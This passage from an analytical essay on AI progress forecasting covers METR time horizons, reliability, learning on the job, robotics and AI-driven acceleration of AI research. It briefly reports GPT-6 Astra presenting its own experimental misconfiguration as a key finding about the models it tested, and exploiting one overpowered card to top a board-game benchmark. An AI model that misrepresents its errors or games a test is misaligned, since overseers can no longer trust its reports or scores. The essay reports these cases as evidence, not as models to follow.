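| METR's curve, slope as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.8 hours | 16 minutes | 9% |

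Hamilton found that METR's curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull, but not by enough to decide between them. Ord concludes that 99% horizons, which much useful work requires, are "deeply uncertain". The 50% trend is therefore a poor basis for plans that depend on them.

Even the apparent fall in failure rates during a task may be a statistical artifact. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that differences between tasks can make an agent's failure rate seem to fall when it doesn't. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other, easier half. Overall, it would succeed on 73% of one-hour tasks and 45% of four-hour tasks. With a single constant failure rate for all tasks, success would drop from 73% to 28%, so an analyst who saw only the totals would conclude that the agent fails less as it goes along. In fact, its failure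 rate is constant on every task, and the successes at four hours come almost entirely from the easier half.

Running an agent repeatedly on the same task helps separate the two explanations. If failures were random slips, an agent would often succeed on one run and fail on the next. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on task length. Models seem able to do some tasks and not others, and retrying helps less than one might hope.

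Zhao also tested an assumption behind any half-life calculation, that the first part of a long task is as easy as the same steps on their own. In four preregistered experiments on two open reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. Much of the drop came from the longer lists that the model had to consult in the prompt. The task was synthetic, so the size of the effect may not carry over to software projects, but an agent that reliably does a day's work might still do the first day of a month-long project less well.

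### Why horizons keep growing

These curves describe one agent at one time. To explain the trend, something has to make failures rarer with each new model. The simplest account goes back to the chain of independent steps that must all succeed. If each step fails with probability ε, the number of steps n that a model gets through half the time is roughly

n = 0.69/ε.

An error rate of 1% gives a horizon of 69 steps, and halving the error rate gives about 138. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) combines this relationship with the finding that error typically falls as a power law in compute. If compute grows exponentially, the error rate falls exponentially and the horizon rises exponentially.

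On this account, the trend lasts only as long as the growth in inputs. If effective compute has been growing about sixfold a year and horizons tenfold, horizons grow as effective compute to the power of 1.3. If spending levels off, hardware would add only the 1.4-fold growth a year that Nesov calculated. With algorithms and data still improving efficiency 1.9-fold a year, horizons would then grow about 3.5-fold a year, close to the old seven-month doubling. These figures are crude, and the exponent could change, but they suggest that a spending slowdown would return the trend to its earlier pace rather than end it.

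Another explanation is that developers fix the most common failures first. Early fixes are easy because the same few flaws spoil many attempts, but the remaining flaws are harder to find. An agent with a 27-hour half-life fails about once in every 39 hours of human task time, so a flaw behind one failure in a hundred would turn up about once in 3,900 hours. To keep horizons doubling, developers would have to find and remove ever rarer flaws at an increasing pace. Millions of users now supply examples of failure, which makes this easier, but mostly for tasks of the lengths people already give AI.

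Explaining the trend by growth in training data and reinforcement learning leads to a similar forecast, but with a different limit. On this view, an agent fails when it meets a subtask its training did not prepare it for, which fits the unanimous runs well. More practice leaves fewer unfamiliar subtasks, but practice is easy to generate only for tasks whose results can be checked, so long horizons in software won't necessarily carry over to other work. The faster growth since 2024 would also be partly temporary, because reinforcement learning's share of compute can't keep rising. If growth stayed at its current pace for six months and then returned to doubling every seven months, the horizon would be about 155 hours in November 2027.

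### Three measures that accelerated and one that did not

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI progress had sped up. It used four measures: its own capability index, METR's 50% horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and compared how well the curves predicted later results, mainly over the following six months.

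On the first three measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for models without reasoning training and one for models with it. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line was the best predictor, with no sign of acceleration.

The three measures that agree are less independent than they look, since all of them draw heavily on programming and mathematics. The exception, WeirdML, is also a programming test, but it allows a model only five submissions and no outside tools, whereas METR's agents can run commands and look at the results. Some of the growth in horizons may therefore come from better use of tools and repeated attempts, which would still be a real gain for anyone who lets an agent work that way. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it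 could have missed a change in the trend.

The paper's tests did not settle the future growth rate. Several curves that bend upward predicted nearly as well as the two lines, and on some measures these included curves that imply even faster growth. Extending the 3.6-month doubling therefore means choosing one of several trends that fit the past about equally well.

### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

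METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs because they need no cooperation with other people or agents, place few limits on resources, and can be scored by a program. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the METR trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on the work AI does for their own staff. By Naam's calculation, for the same models, the METR trend implies an 80% horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

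Naam also estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because the larger ones may compare one company's models with another's.

Both sets of ratios use inferred METR horizons, because Naam had no METR measurements for these models and converted their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index instead. Even a directly measured 80% horizon can be sensitive to how task difficulty is modeled. Zhao cites an analysis by Moss in which accounting for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

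The best reply to Naam is that some tasks are impossible at any level of skill, perhaps because the request was unclear or a necessary file was missing. Naam lists "impossible tasks" among the objections that critics raised. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which on METR's curve cuts its 80% horizon by a factor of four. If 19.4% are impossible, it has to succeed on more than 99% of the rest, which cuts the horizon by a factor of 33. Above 20%, no agent can reach 80%, so none has an 80% horizon. A modest share of impossible requests could therefore account for the whole gap, though nobody has shown that the share at either company is that high.

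Comparing 50% horizons would be a good test of this reply. With 19.4% of requests impossible, the 50% horizon shrinks by a factor of only 1.6. If the internal 50% horizons fall short by much more than that, most of the gap must come from something else, such as the difference between real projects and METR's self-contained tasks.

Naam also found that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict. A fixed share of impossible requests can't explain the slower growth, because it would shorten old and new horizons by the same factor. Staff may have given newer models harder work of the same length. To test this, OpenAI would have to run its newer models on the June requests.

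Outside software, the time a task takes humans may also be a poor guide to its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite work by Mertens and colleagues in which human time only weakly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR found the same for understanding videos. Where this is so, a time horizon, whether short or long, is not a useful summary of AI ability.

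METR's chart can be accurate for METR's tasks and still reveal little about a working day at OpenAI, so Naam's title goes too far. But the critique limits what forecasters can infer from the chart. The de-risked fourfold rise, which would take the horizon from 27 hours to about 108, covers only software tasks with clear instructions and checkable results. For ordinary work, four months of data from one company are too few to establish a trend in horizons, and there is not yet a tested way to convert METR's growth rate into a rate for other tasks.

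## Abilities that more compute may not deliver

METR's trend covers tasks that a program can score. It leaves out many valuable abilities, including good judgment, learning a particular job and handling physical objects. The chips now on order will probably improve all of these somewhat, but each also depends on something besides compute.

### Work that is hard to score

Work is hard to score when nobody can tell quickly and cheaply whether a result is good. Sometimes the standard is vague, as it is for a clear chart or a persuasive essay. Sometimes the standard is clear but the verdict comes late, since a research direction may take a year to pay off or fail. The usual argument that AI will improve slowly at such work has three premises:

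1. Reinforcement learning improves a model at some kind of work only if something scores its attempts.
2. Scores are cheap and reliable only for checkable tasks.
3. Skill learned on checkable tasks carries over only weakly to other work.

If all of this is true, a developer who spends ten times as much on reinforcement learning will get a model that is much better at programming and mathematics but only slightly better at editing or managing research.

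In November 2026, an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. Scott Aaronson reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof was verified in Lean, a program that checks every logical step. A checker like Lean can score millions of attempts without human help. The proof shows how far an ability can improve when reliable scores are available, but it is little evidence about work without them. People had also already chosen the problem, and a proof checker cannot be used to judge whether a conjecture is worth proving.

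The premise about rewards is true of reinforcement learning, but models also learn in other ways. Pretraining doesn't reward good judgment, but a model that learns to predict good editors' writing probably picks up some of what they know. Developers also pay people to write examples for models to imitate. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) quotes the researcher Beren Millidge as saying that billions of dollars go to PhDs, doctors and other experts who write questions and example answers.

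People can also score work that programs can't. Suppose a developer wants to score 16 attempts at each of 10,000 problems, and an expert paid $100 an hour needs an hour to judge each attempt. The scoring would cost $16 million. A company that spends $40 billion a year on compute could afford that for a few important skills, but not for every skill. Spending more also wouldn't shorten the wait when a result takes a year to arrive.

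Using a model as the judge would be cheaper, but current models are poor judges of this kind of work. METR asked models to score philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that the models did worse than people. Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Training a model against such a judge would push it towards whatever the judge already scores highly.

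The premise about transfer is the hardest to settle. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritize. In the autumn, METR (2026) found that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step up from Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, based mainly on a task about training a small language model quickly. These results suggest that the models' judgment lags behind their performance on verifiable tasks, but not that it has stopped improving.

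Kinniment and colleagues find progress on hard-to-score tasks. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful. Yet METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while the models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both findings can be right if a design can be competent without being worth using. The verbal grades indicate improvement, but nobody can extrapolate a rate of progress from them. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-score tasks to remain difficult to establish.

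The argument also calls for caution because a similar one has failed before. Erdil quotes a 2013 economics paper by Frey and Osborne, who expected computers to do relatively well when the criteria for success are quantifiable. Deep learning then produced systems that could write prose and draw pictures, although nobody had reduced good prose to a formula. The current argument is better founded because it rests on how reinforcement learning works, and Erdil accepts that clear criteria make this training easier. But it could fail in the same way if researchers found a good training signal in ordinary work that nobody has scored.

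### Epoch AI's trial on its own staff's work

Epoch AI has tested models on hard-to-score work more directly, by giving them its own employees' tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round in *The Epoch Brief*. In October, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data center research and research design. Each model received about as much context as a new hire would, and had its own workspace and Google account. It got one attempt at each task, with no human help.

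In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders held the models' work to the standards that Epoch AI applies to its staff, so a score of 100% would mean that the organization could hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements. They would have rejected or revised every one of these outputs had a person submitted it.

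One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes shows why such work is hard to score. In a pilot experiment, it set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A program that checked only whether the experiment ran and the report was complete would have missed the mistake. In a design task, Fable 5.1 drew a cluttered graph despite having many examples of Epoch AI's style, while a human designer drew a clean, simple one.

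*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round of tests, run in November with newer models. Again, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analyzing a data center.

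The headline result makes the models look less capable than they are. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch AI removed that task from the evaluation and now partly automates basic charting in its daily work. An evaluation that drops tasks once models can do them will tend to show models failing at the rest.

For a forecaster, the gap between the two leading models is more informative. They roughly tie on Epoch AI's capability index, so a forecaster who knew only those scores would have expected similar results on Epoch AI's own work, but they are 17 points apart there. Hard-to-score work therefore fails the requirement for a tested relation, even though most of its inputs are committed. Further improvement is likely, but there is no good basis for predicting its size. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points between reports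 published less than four weeks apart, while OpenAI's did not rise.

### Reliability

A reliable agent succeeds nearly every time, and how reliable it has to be depends on the cost of a mistake. In Asterisk, Narayanan used this to explain why AI research tools were more useful in 2025 than shopping agents. A user can ignore a bad report, but a wrong purchase costs money. Suppose each success saves $20 of labor, each failure costs c dollars, and the agent succeeds with probability p. Using the agent pays off when

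p > c / (c + 20).

The agent needs to succeed more than half the time if a failure costs $20, and 99% of the time if it costs $2,000.

Narayanan's claim that more compute would not solve reliability without new ideas has only partly held up. On METR's curve, with the slope found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model with a 27-hour horizon should complete about 96% of one-hour tasks. The best model of early 2025 completed about half. Agents have therefore become much more reliable on checkable tasks of a fixed length. Developers changed their training methods while they added compute, so compute alone may not have been enough, but ordinary research could supply whatever else these tasks needed.

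A cleaner test of the claim is to spend more compute on the same model, for example by running it three times and taking the majority answer. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its failures are independent, this raises its success rate to 97%, but if it fails on the same tasks every time, the rate stays at 90%. In METR's data, repeated runs of the same task mostly had the same outcome, which is closer to the second case, so Narayanan still looks right on this narrower reading of the claim.

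Agents are also less reliable in ordinary use than on tests. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours had needed a human to intervene at least once. In some cases the user may have changed their mind rather than corrected the agent, but an employer who has to watch the agent for either reason saves less time.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that the model's remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe. They are probably also harder to train away, because it is much easier to write a program that detects an invented citation than one that detects a badly chosen emphasis. Reliability should keep improving where software can catch the failures, but there is no tested basis for predicting improvement elsewhere.

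### Learning on the job

Learning on the job means getting better at a role by doing it, and keeping the improvement. Today's models do this mainly through their context, the text they can read while working, such as instructions, documents, earlier messages and saved notes. Their weights stay the same, so only what the model or the surrounding software saves carries over to the next session.

The alternative is to change the model's weights as it works. The model could then use a skill stored in its weights without first reading about it. But an update that helps with one customer's work might damage other abilities, and the developer would have to store and test a separate version for every customer.

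A long context can replace some of this learning, but it fills up. An agent that reads and writes 50,000 tokens an hour would fill a million-token context in 20 hours, while six months of full-time work would produce about 50 million tokens. The agent can keep summaries, but it has to predict what will matter later. Some skills are also hard to put into notes, such as recognizing a colleague's voice on the phone.

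Patel describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or merely looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks this reply missed what makes human workers valuable, which is that they can learn such tasks from experience and a few explanations. A model would need custom training for the way this laboratory prepares its slides, and again for the next small task.

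Patel also draws an inference from developers' spending in 2025 on practice environments in which models learned to use web browsers and spreadsheets. If models will soon learn on the job, Patel argues, this preparation is pointless, and if they won't, human-level AI is not imminent. The argument is weaker than it looks, because a company may teach a model to use spreadsheets to bring in revenue this year, whatever it expects to happen in five years. Patel grants that it makes sense to teach common tools once, during training. The stronger part of the case is that most jobs also need many skills specific to one company, which no developer can teach a model in advance.

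In December 2025, Patel expected that in 2026 a developer would release something it called continual learning, but thought matching human learning might take another 5 to 10 years. Patel did not expect the first company to make progress to pull far ahead of its competitors, because others would soon copy the method. Returns would also diminish, since the millionth copy of an AI consultant would rarely notice anything important that the others had missed.

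Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that a model can't acquire this ability by imitation. Suppose a developer trains a model on the records of someone who spends years mastering a new field. To imitate that person's work at the end, the model would need to know what the person had learned by then. Byrnes argues that the only practical way to find out what a learning process produces after millions of steps is to run those steps, changing the weights along the way, which a model with fixed weights can't do. He extends the argument to reinforcement learning, because a model trained to be a good learner still has fixed weights once training stops.

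Byrnes therefore expects a model to fail if its context contains many complex, connected ideas that were absent from its training data. Researchers could test this by writing a textbook for an invented field and seeing whether models can do the harder exercises. Even if Byrnes is right, it is unclear how much of an ordinary job requires this kind of learning. Much of what an employee knows after six months is facts and preferences, such as who approves expenses and how the manager likes reports, and those fit easily into notes.

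Nesov thinks the more important missing piece is a general form of reinforcement learning. On this view, current methods can already make a model superhuman at the narrow skills they target, but people have to build the training tasks for each skill by hand. If a model could set up this training itself whenever it lacked a skill, it would have much of what Patel is asking for.

Nesov also discusses rewarding a model for predicting the next word of ordinary text after reasoning about it. This would give reinforcement learning as wide a range of subjects as pretraining, but it would need far more compute for each word, so Nesov thought it probably impractical before about 2028. A critic replied that making the model larger would be a more efficient way to predict text. If Nesov is right, more compute could deliver general skills, but only through a method that nobody has shown to work at scale.

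### Two tests of learning from experience

Results from 2026 conflict on whether models learn from experience even within their context. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a test in which models play a fairly obscure board game repeatedly and take notes between attempts. The game is almost entirely card-based and involves little spatial reasoning, so poor vision should not hold a model back. In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported little evidence of learning. Frontier models did not improve over 30 playthroughs and scored far below expert humans.

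By October, GPT-6 Astra was getting a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI has since banned from the test. Finding the card took some skill, but a high score doesn't show learning unless later attempts go better than earlier ones.

Newer models can be much better at a game than older ones without having learned from practice. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months, frontier models went from struggling to beat Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. The game is nearly a decade old, so the models' training data included a lot about it. Epoch AI therefore also tested them on a sequel released in 2026. At the sequel's hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 35% of runs, compared with about 95% for top human players. The models can evidently apply general skill to a newer game,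 but the improvement came from new releases, and employers want a model that improves between releases.

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* reports more favorable results. Agents work for a long time on tasks in unfamiliar environments, with feedback such as test failures and experimental results. Their average performance fit an S-shaped curve almost perfectly (R² = 0.998). Learning speed also seemed to double about every three months across generations of frontier models, which would multiply it by 16 in a year.

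Averages over many tasks tend to be smooth, so the close fit is less impressive than it seems. An agent can also improve on a task by trying many solutions and keeping the best, without learning anything that helps with the next task. A better test would give it a series of related tasks and measure whether it starts the later ones with an advantage. The models made no progress on EBR-bench, which is closer to that design.

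ByteDance's curve covers improvement within one long task, while learning a job requires gains that last for months and carry over to new work. Learning on the job therefore does not yet meet the requirement for a tested relation, though the curve may be the start of one. Because the right method is unknown, learning on the job may also fail the requirement for committed inputs.

### Physical work

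Even optimistic judgments of current AI tend to leave out physical work, such as packing boxes or repairing pipes. Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" a general intelligence, but the definition covers only intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer.

Robots have made progress, though. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that used Google DeepMind's models to pick and pack car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines, with a success rate of 96%. This was a proof of concept, and a factory may need a higher rate. If the figure applies to each part and the robot handles one part a minute, it would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift, and someone would have to be there to deal with each failure.

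General-purpose language models can now control robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested such models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. With so few episodes, its true success rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. Simulators also simplify friction, soft materials and faulty sensors, so the rate on a real robot would probably be lower. Still, the result is some evidence that the model's abilities transfer to robot control, since it is mainly a system for text and code.

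In March 2025, Erdil wrote that the field had no good benchmarks for robotics, and that the systems of the time would do very badly on such benchmarks if they existed. Erdil considered it unreasonable to forecast by extending a straight line through such scores, which might have put success decades or even centuries away. A score of 61% less than two years later supports that warning, even though it was achieved in simulation.

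A lack of data is the main constraint on physical work by robots. Language models could learn from text that people had already written, but no comparable store of robot experience exists. Videos show how a hand moves, but not the forces it applies or the commands that would make a robot do the same. Developers usually have to record people operating robots by remote control, and an hour of experience takes an hour to collect. They also have to record in many places. Patel describes developers going into a thousand different homes to teach robots to pick up dishes and fold laundry.

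Training a robot might take as many tokens of movement as the 1.4 trillion tokens of text used to train Chinchilla. If a robot records ten tokens a second, collecting that many would take roughly 39 million hours. Ten thousand people working full time would need about two years, and at $25 an hour their wages would come to about $1 billion. A token of movement may be much more or less useful for training than a token of text, and the robots would cost extra. But the wages would be far below the $22–28 billion cost of the Abilene data center, so the obstacle is partly that the recording has to happen in real time.

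Developers can avoid some of this with simulation, where a robot can practice thousands of times faster and a program can score the result. This works best when the simulator models the physics accurately. Walking on a hard floor is easier to simulate than folding a wet towel, so simulated practice should help with some jobs much more than others.

Patel argues that robotics needs a better learning algorithm and disputes that it is fundamentally a data problem. With very little training, a person can operate existing robots remotely and do useful work, so the hardware is already good enough. Erdil's comparison with the brain supports this view. A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, and for most tasks developers can already match the amount of data a person sees in that time. People may learn physical skills from so little data because evolution gave them very efficient algorithms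 for perception and movement.

These views are compatible, because data are the constraint only for algorithms that need a lot of them. Current methods need recordings of robots at work to learn physical tasks, and the data centers under construction will supply computing power but not those recordings, so the necessary inputs are not yet committed. A company could change that within a few years by paying for a very large collection, and researchers could then measure how performance improves as the collection grows. A much better learning algorithm might make the collection unnecessary, but nobody can predict when one will be discovered.

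## AI doing AI research, and why it widens long-range forecasts

AI systems might find some of the missing methods themselves. Developers already use models to write research code, run experiments and suggest ideas, though people came up with most of the ideas behind the 2026 fall in OpenAI's loss. If better models speed up research, developers improve their algorithms and data sooner, effective compute grows faster, and the next models are better still. Researchers call this feedback recursive self-improvement, or an intelligence explosion if it keeps speeding up. Few people doubt the feedback exists, but there is disagreement about whether it is strong enough to sustain itself.

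### The return to research effort

A simple equation shows what the disagreement turns on. Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much effective compute a developer gets from each unit of real compute, and let I be the amount of research done per month. Then

growth rate of A = k × I / A^(1/r).

The constant k sets the overall speed. Dividing by a power of A accounts for ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones run out. The return to research effort, r, is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

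While people do the research, I grows only as fast as companies can hire. Suppose instead that AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips. Better software lets the same chips do proportionally more research, so I rises in step with A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = k × A^(1 − 1/r).

Growth speeds up as A rises if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1, because in that case the AI researchers don't improve fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. The table shows how much efficiency would grow if the first doubling took six months.

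| r | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2-fold | 3.6-fold | 9.5-fold | 40-fold |
| 1.0 | 2-fold | 4-fold | 16-fold | 256-fold |
| 1.2 | 2-fold | 4.4-fold | 31-fold | about 240,000-fold |

The highest and lowest forecasts differ by about a fifth after one year, by a factor of three after two, and by a factor of about 6,000 after four. A forecaster who is unsure whether r is 0.8 or 1.2 can therefore say something useful about next year but almost nothing about 2030. With r at 1.2, the equation gives infinite efficiency after 55 months, so it must stop holding before then, but nobody knows when.

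Davidson describes a common estimate of r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. If efficiency triples each year while inputs grow 2.5-fold, r is ln 3 / ln 2.5, or about 1.2. Both growth rates are hard to measure from outside a company, and small errors in either could move the estimate across the threshold.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

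The most detailed public evidence on the feedback is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR placed the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff inside the company from August 12 to October 29. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, mostly for data analysis.

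METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

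METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses, with what it calls substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On that guess, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one if the current pace is 1.9 times, but only to about 1.3 times if it is 1.4 times. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, so the acceleration comes from people working with AI.

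Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. It said it did this to avoid helping other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which a reader would need to estimate r.

The public part of the evidence is weaker. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that scores for released models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with no lasting change in the rate. The case for a faster trend depends on unreleased models, the latest of which raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

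nostalgebraist's rival explanation, that Anthropic was late to get the benefit of large-scale reasoning training, also remains possible. Epoch AI's public index shows Anthropic's acceleration too, so the company's private scoring did not create it. METR itself thinks that causes other than AI probably influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025. Reasoning training could have started it and AI could have kept it going, but METR's grounds for crediting AI with most of the current speed are among the things Anthropic redacted.

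The result still surprised informed people. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for concern at double the fastest earlier pace, if AI plausibly caused the increase. The company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company already has.

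### From faster progress to faster researchers

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that doubling the pace of progress requires far more than doubling the pace of researchers' work. Effective compute grows through better methods and larger training runs. If each contributed half of past growth and training runs keep growing at the same rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. Cotra puts the required factor at 2 to 3.

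Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally, so that

rate of improvement in methods ∝ labor^(1/2) × experiment compute^(1/2).

With the same compute, tripling the rate of progress takes nine times the labor, and doubling it takes four times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the labor required further. Cotra estimates that it takes about ten times the labor, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because large teams spend much of their time coordinating.

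Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, which is surprisingly close to the calculated figure, but the agreement is less persuasive than it looks because the calculation is sensitive to the assumption of equal weights. For methods to improve 2.5 times as fast, labor must speed up about 4 times if its weight is 0.7, and about 21 times if its weight is 0.3. People may also overestimate how much AI helps them. Staff in an April survey at Anthropic put the speedup in coding at about four times, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) cites a METR study that measured a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times among software developers. METR thought those figures were too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

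### What could weaken the feedback

The need for experiments could stop an explosion even if r is above 1. If labor and experiment compute matter equally and the compute is fixed, research effort rises only as the square root of A. The exponent in the growth equation becomes 1/2 − 1/r, so growth speeds up only if r exceeds 2. Better algorithms partly offset this because a test model reaches a given standard with less compute. If the compute needed for every experiment fell as 1/A, the threshold would return to 1.

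*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence against a severe near-term shortage of experiment compute. It is weaker evidence about later years, when AI might do far more of the thinking and experiments would take up most of the remaining time.

Experiments on small models help only if their results hold for large ones. Some algorithms help only at large scale, and Davidson considers whether this makes estimates of r too high. Suppose researchers discover an algorithm when training runs are small, and its benefit grows as the company runs larger ones. The measured gain then depends partly on the extra chips. During an intelligence explosion, software would improve much faster than the supply of chips would grow, so new algorithms would not get the same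 boost from extra chips.

Davidson uses invented numbers to show how a company could correct for this:

1. The company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026.
2. With the 2025 algorithms, matching the 2026 model would have taken 10^26 operations. The measured gain in efficiency is therefore about 3.3-fold.
3. The company then trains a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10^25 operations.
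4. Matching the smaller model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 2.5 × 10^25 operations, so the corrected gain is 2.5-fold.

Davidson concludes that the correction is probably small, because companies are likely to measure their progress every few months, and compute grows little in that time. If r is far above the threshold, a small correction hardly matters. But the numbers in the example would lower an estimated r of 1.2 by about a quarter, to 0.9, changing the forecast from an explosion to a slowdown. Davidson therefore wants companies to publish the results of such tests.

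Weak research judgment could also hold AI back, since a model that writes perfect code for pointless experiments wastes compute. Two benchmarks from 2026 give very different results on this ability. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models a fixed research problem and had them design experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. It credited a model with twice an expert's judgment if the model reached the expert's score with half the experimental compute. On this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 did 2.3 times as well as the best human attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost.

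By that measure, the best models' judgment has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores show no such acceleration. One possible reason is that improvement slows towards the end of a research project, so reaching a slightly higher score takes much more compute. The measure of compute saved would then rise quickly even if the finished research improved only slightly.

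*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers largely agreed. Human researchers matched the preferred answer an estimated 77% of the time and Claude Fable 5 60%, where guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, the model's true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. Models may therefore be much better at working on a given problem than at choosing one, as one would expect if training works best on tasks with quick, reliable scores.

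### Rapid progress without an explosion

In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects AI to speed up engineering enormously. Measures such as training speed and cost per answer are easy to check, so agents can keep improving them. Lambert thinks models will be superhuman at programming large groups of chips within a few years, and that AI could automate research on pretraining architecture and data selection in two to three years. But these efficiency gains run out as software approaches the hardware's limits. Lambert expects cheaper and more useful models, but doubts that easier experiments will make them dramatically different in nature.

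This is a larger concession than the title suggests. If AI automates research on architecture and data, it takes over much of the work that raises effective compute. Lambert's conclusion then depends on whether more effective compute leads to new abilities outside mathematics and programming, which is uncertain because loss is only weakly linked to ability.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. For example, if a 10% improvement in AI leads to research that improves it by another 1–2%, and each later gain shrinks in the same proportion, the gains add up to 11–12.5% and then the process stops. For the feedback to sustain itself, each 10% would have to lead to another 10%. Naam also points out that companies have needed exponentially more resources just to keep up the pace, so better AI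 may only offset the growing difficulty of research.

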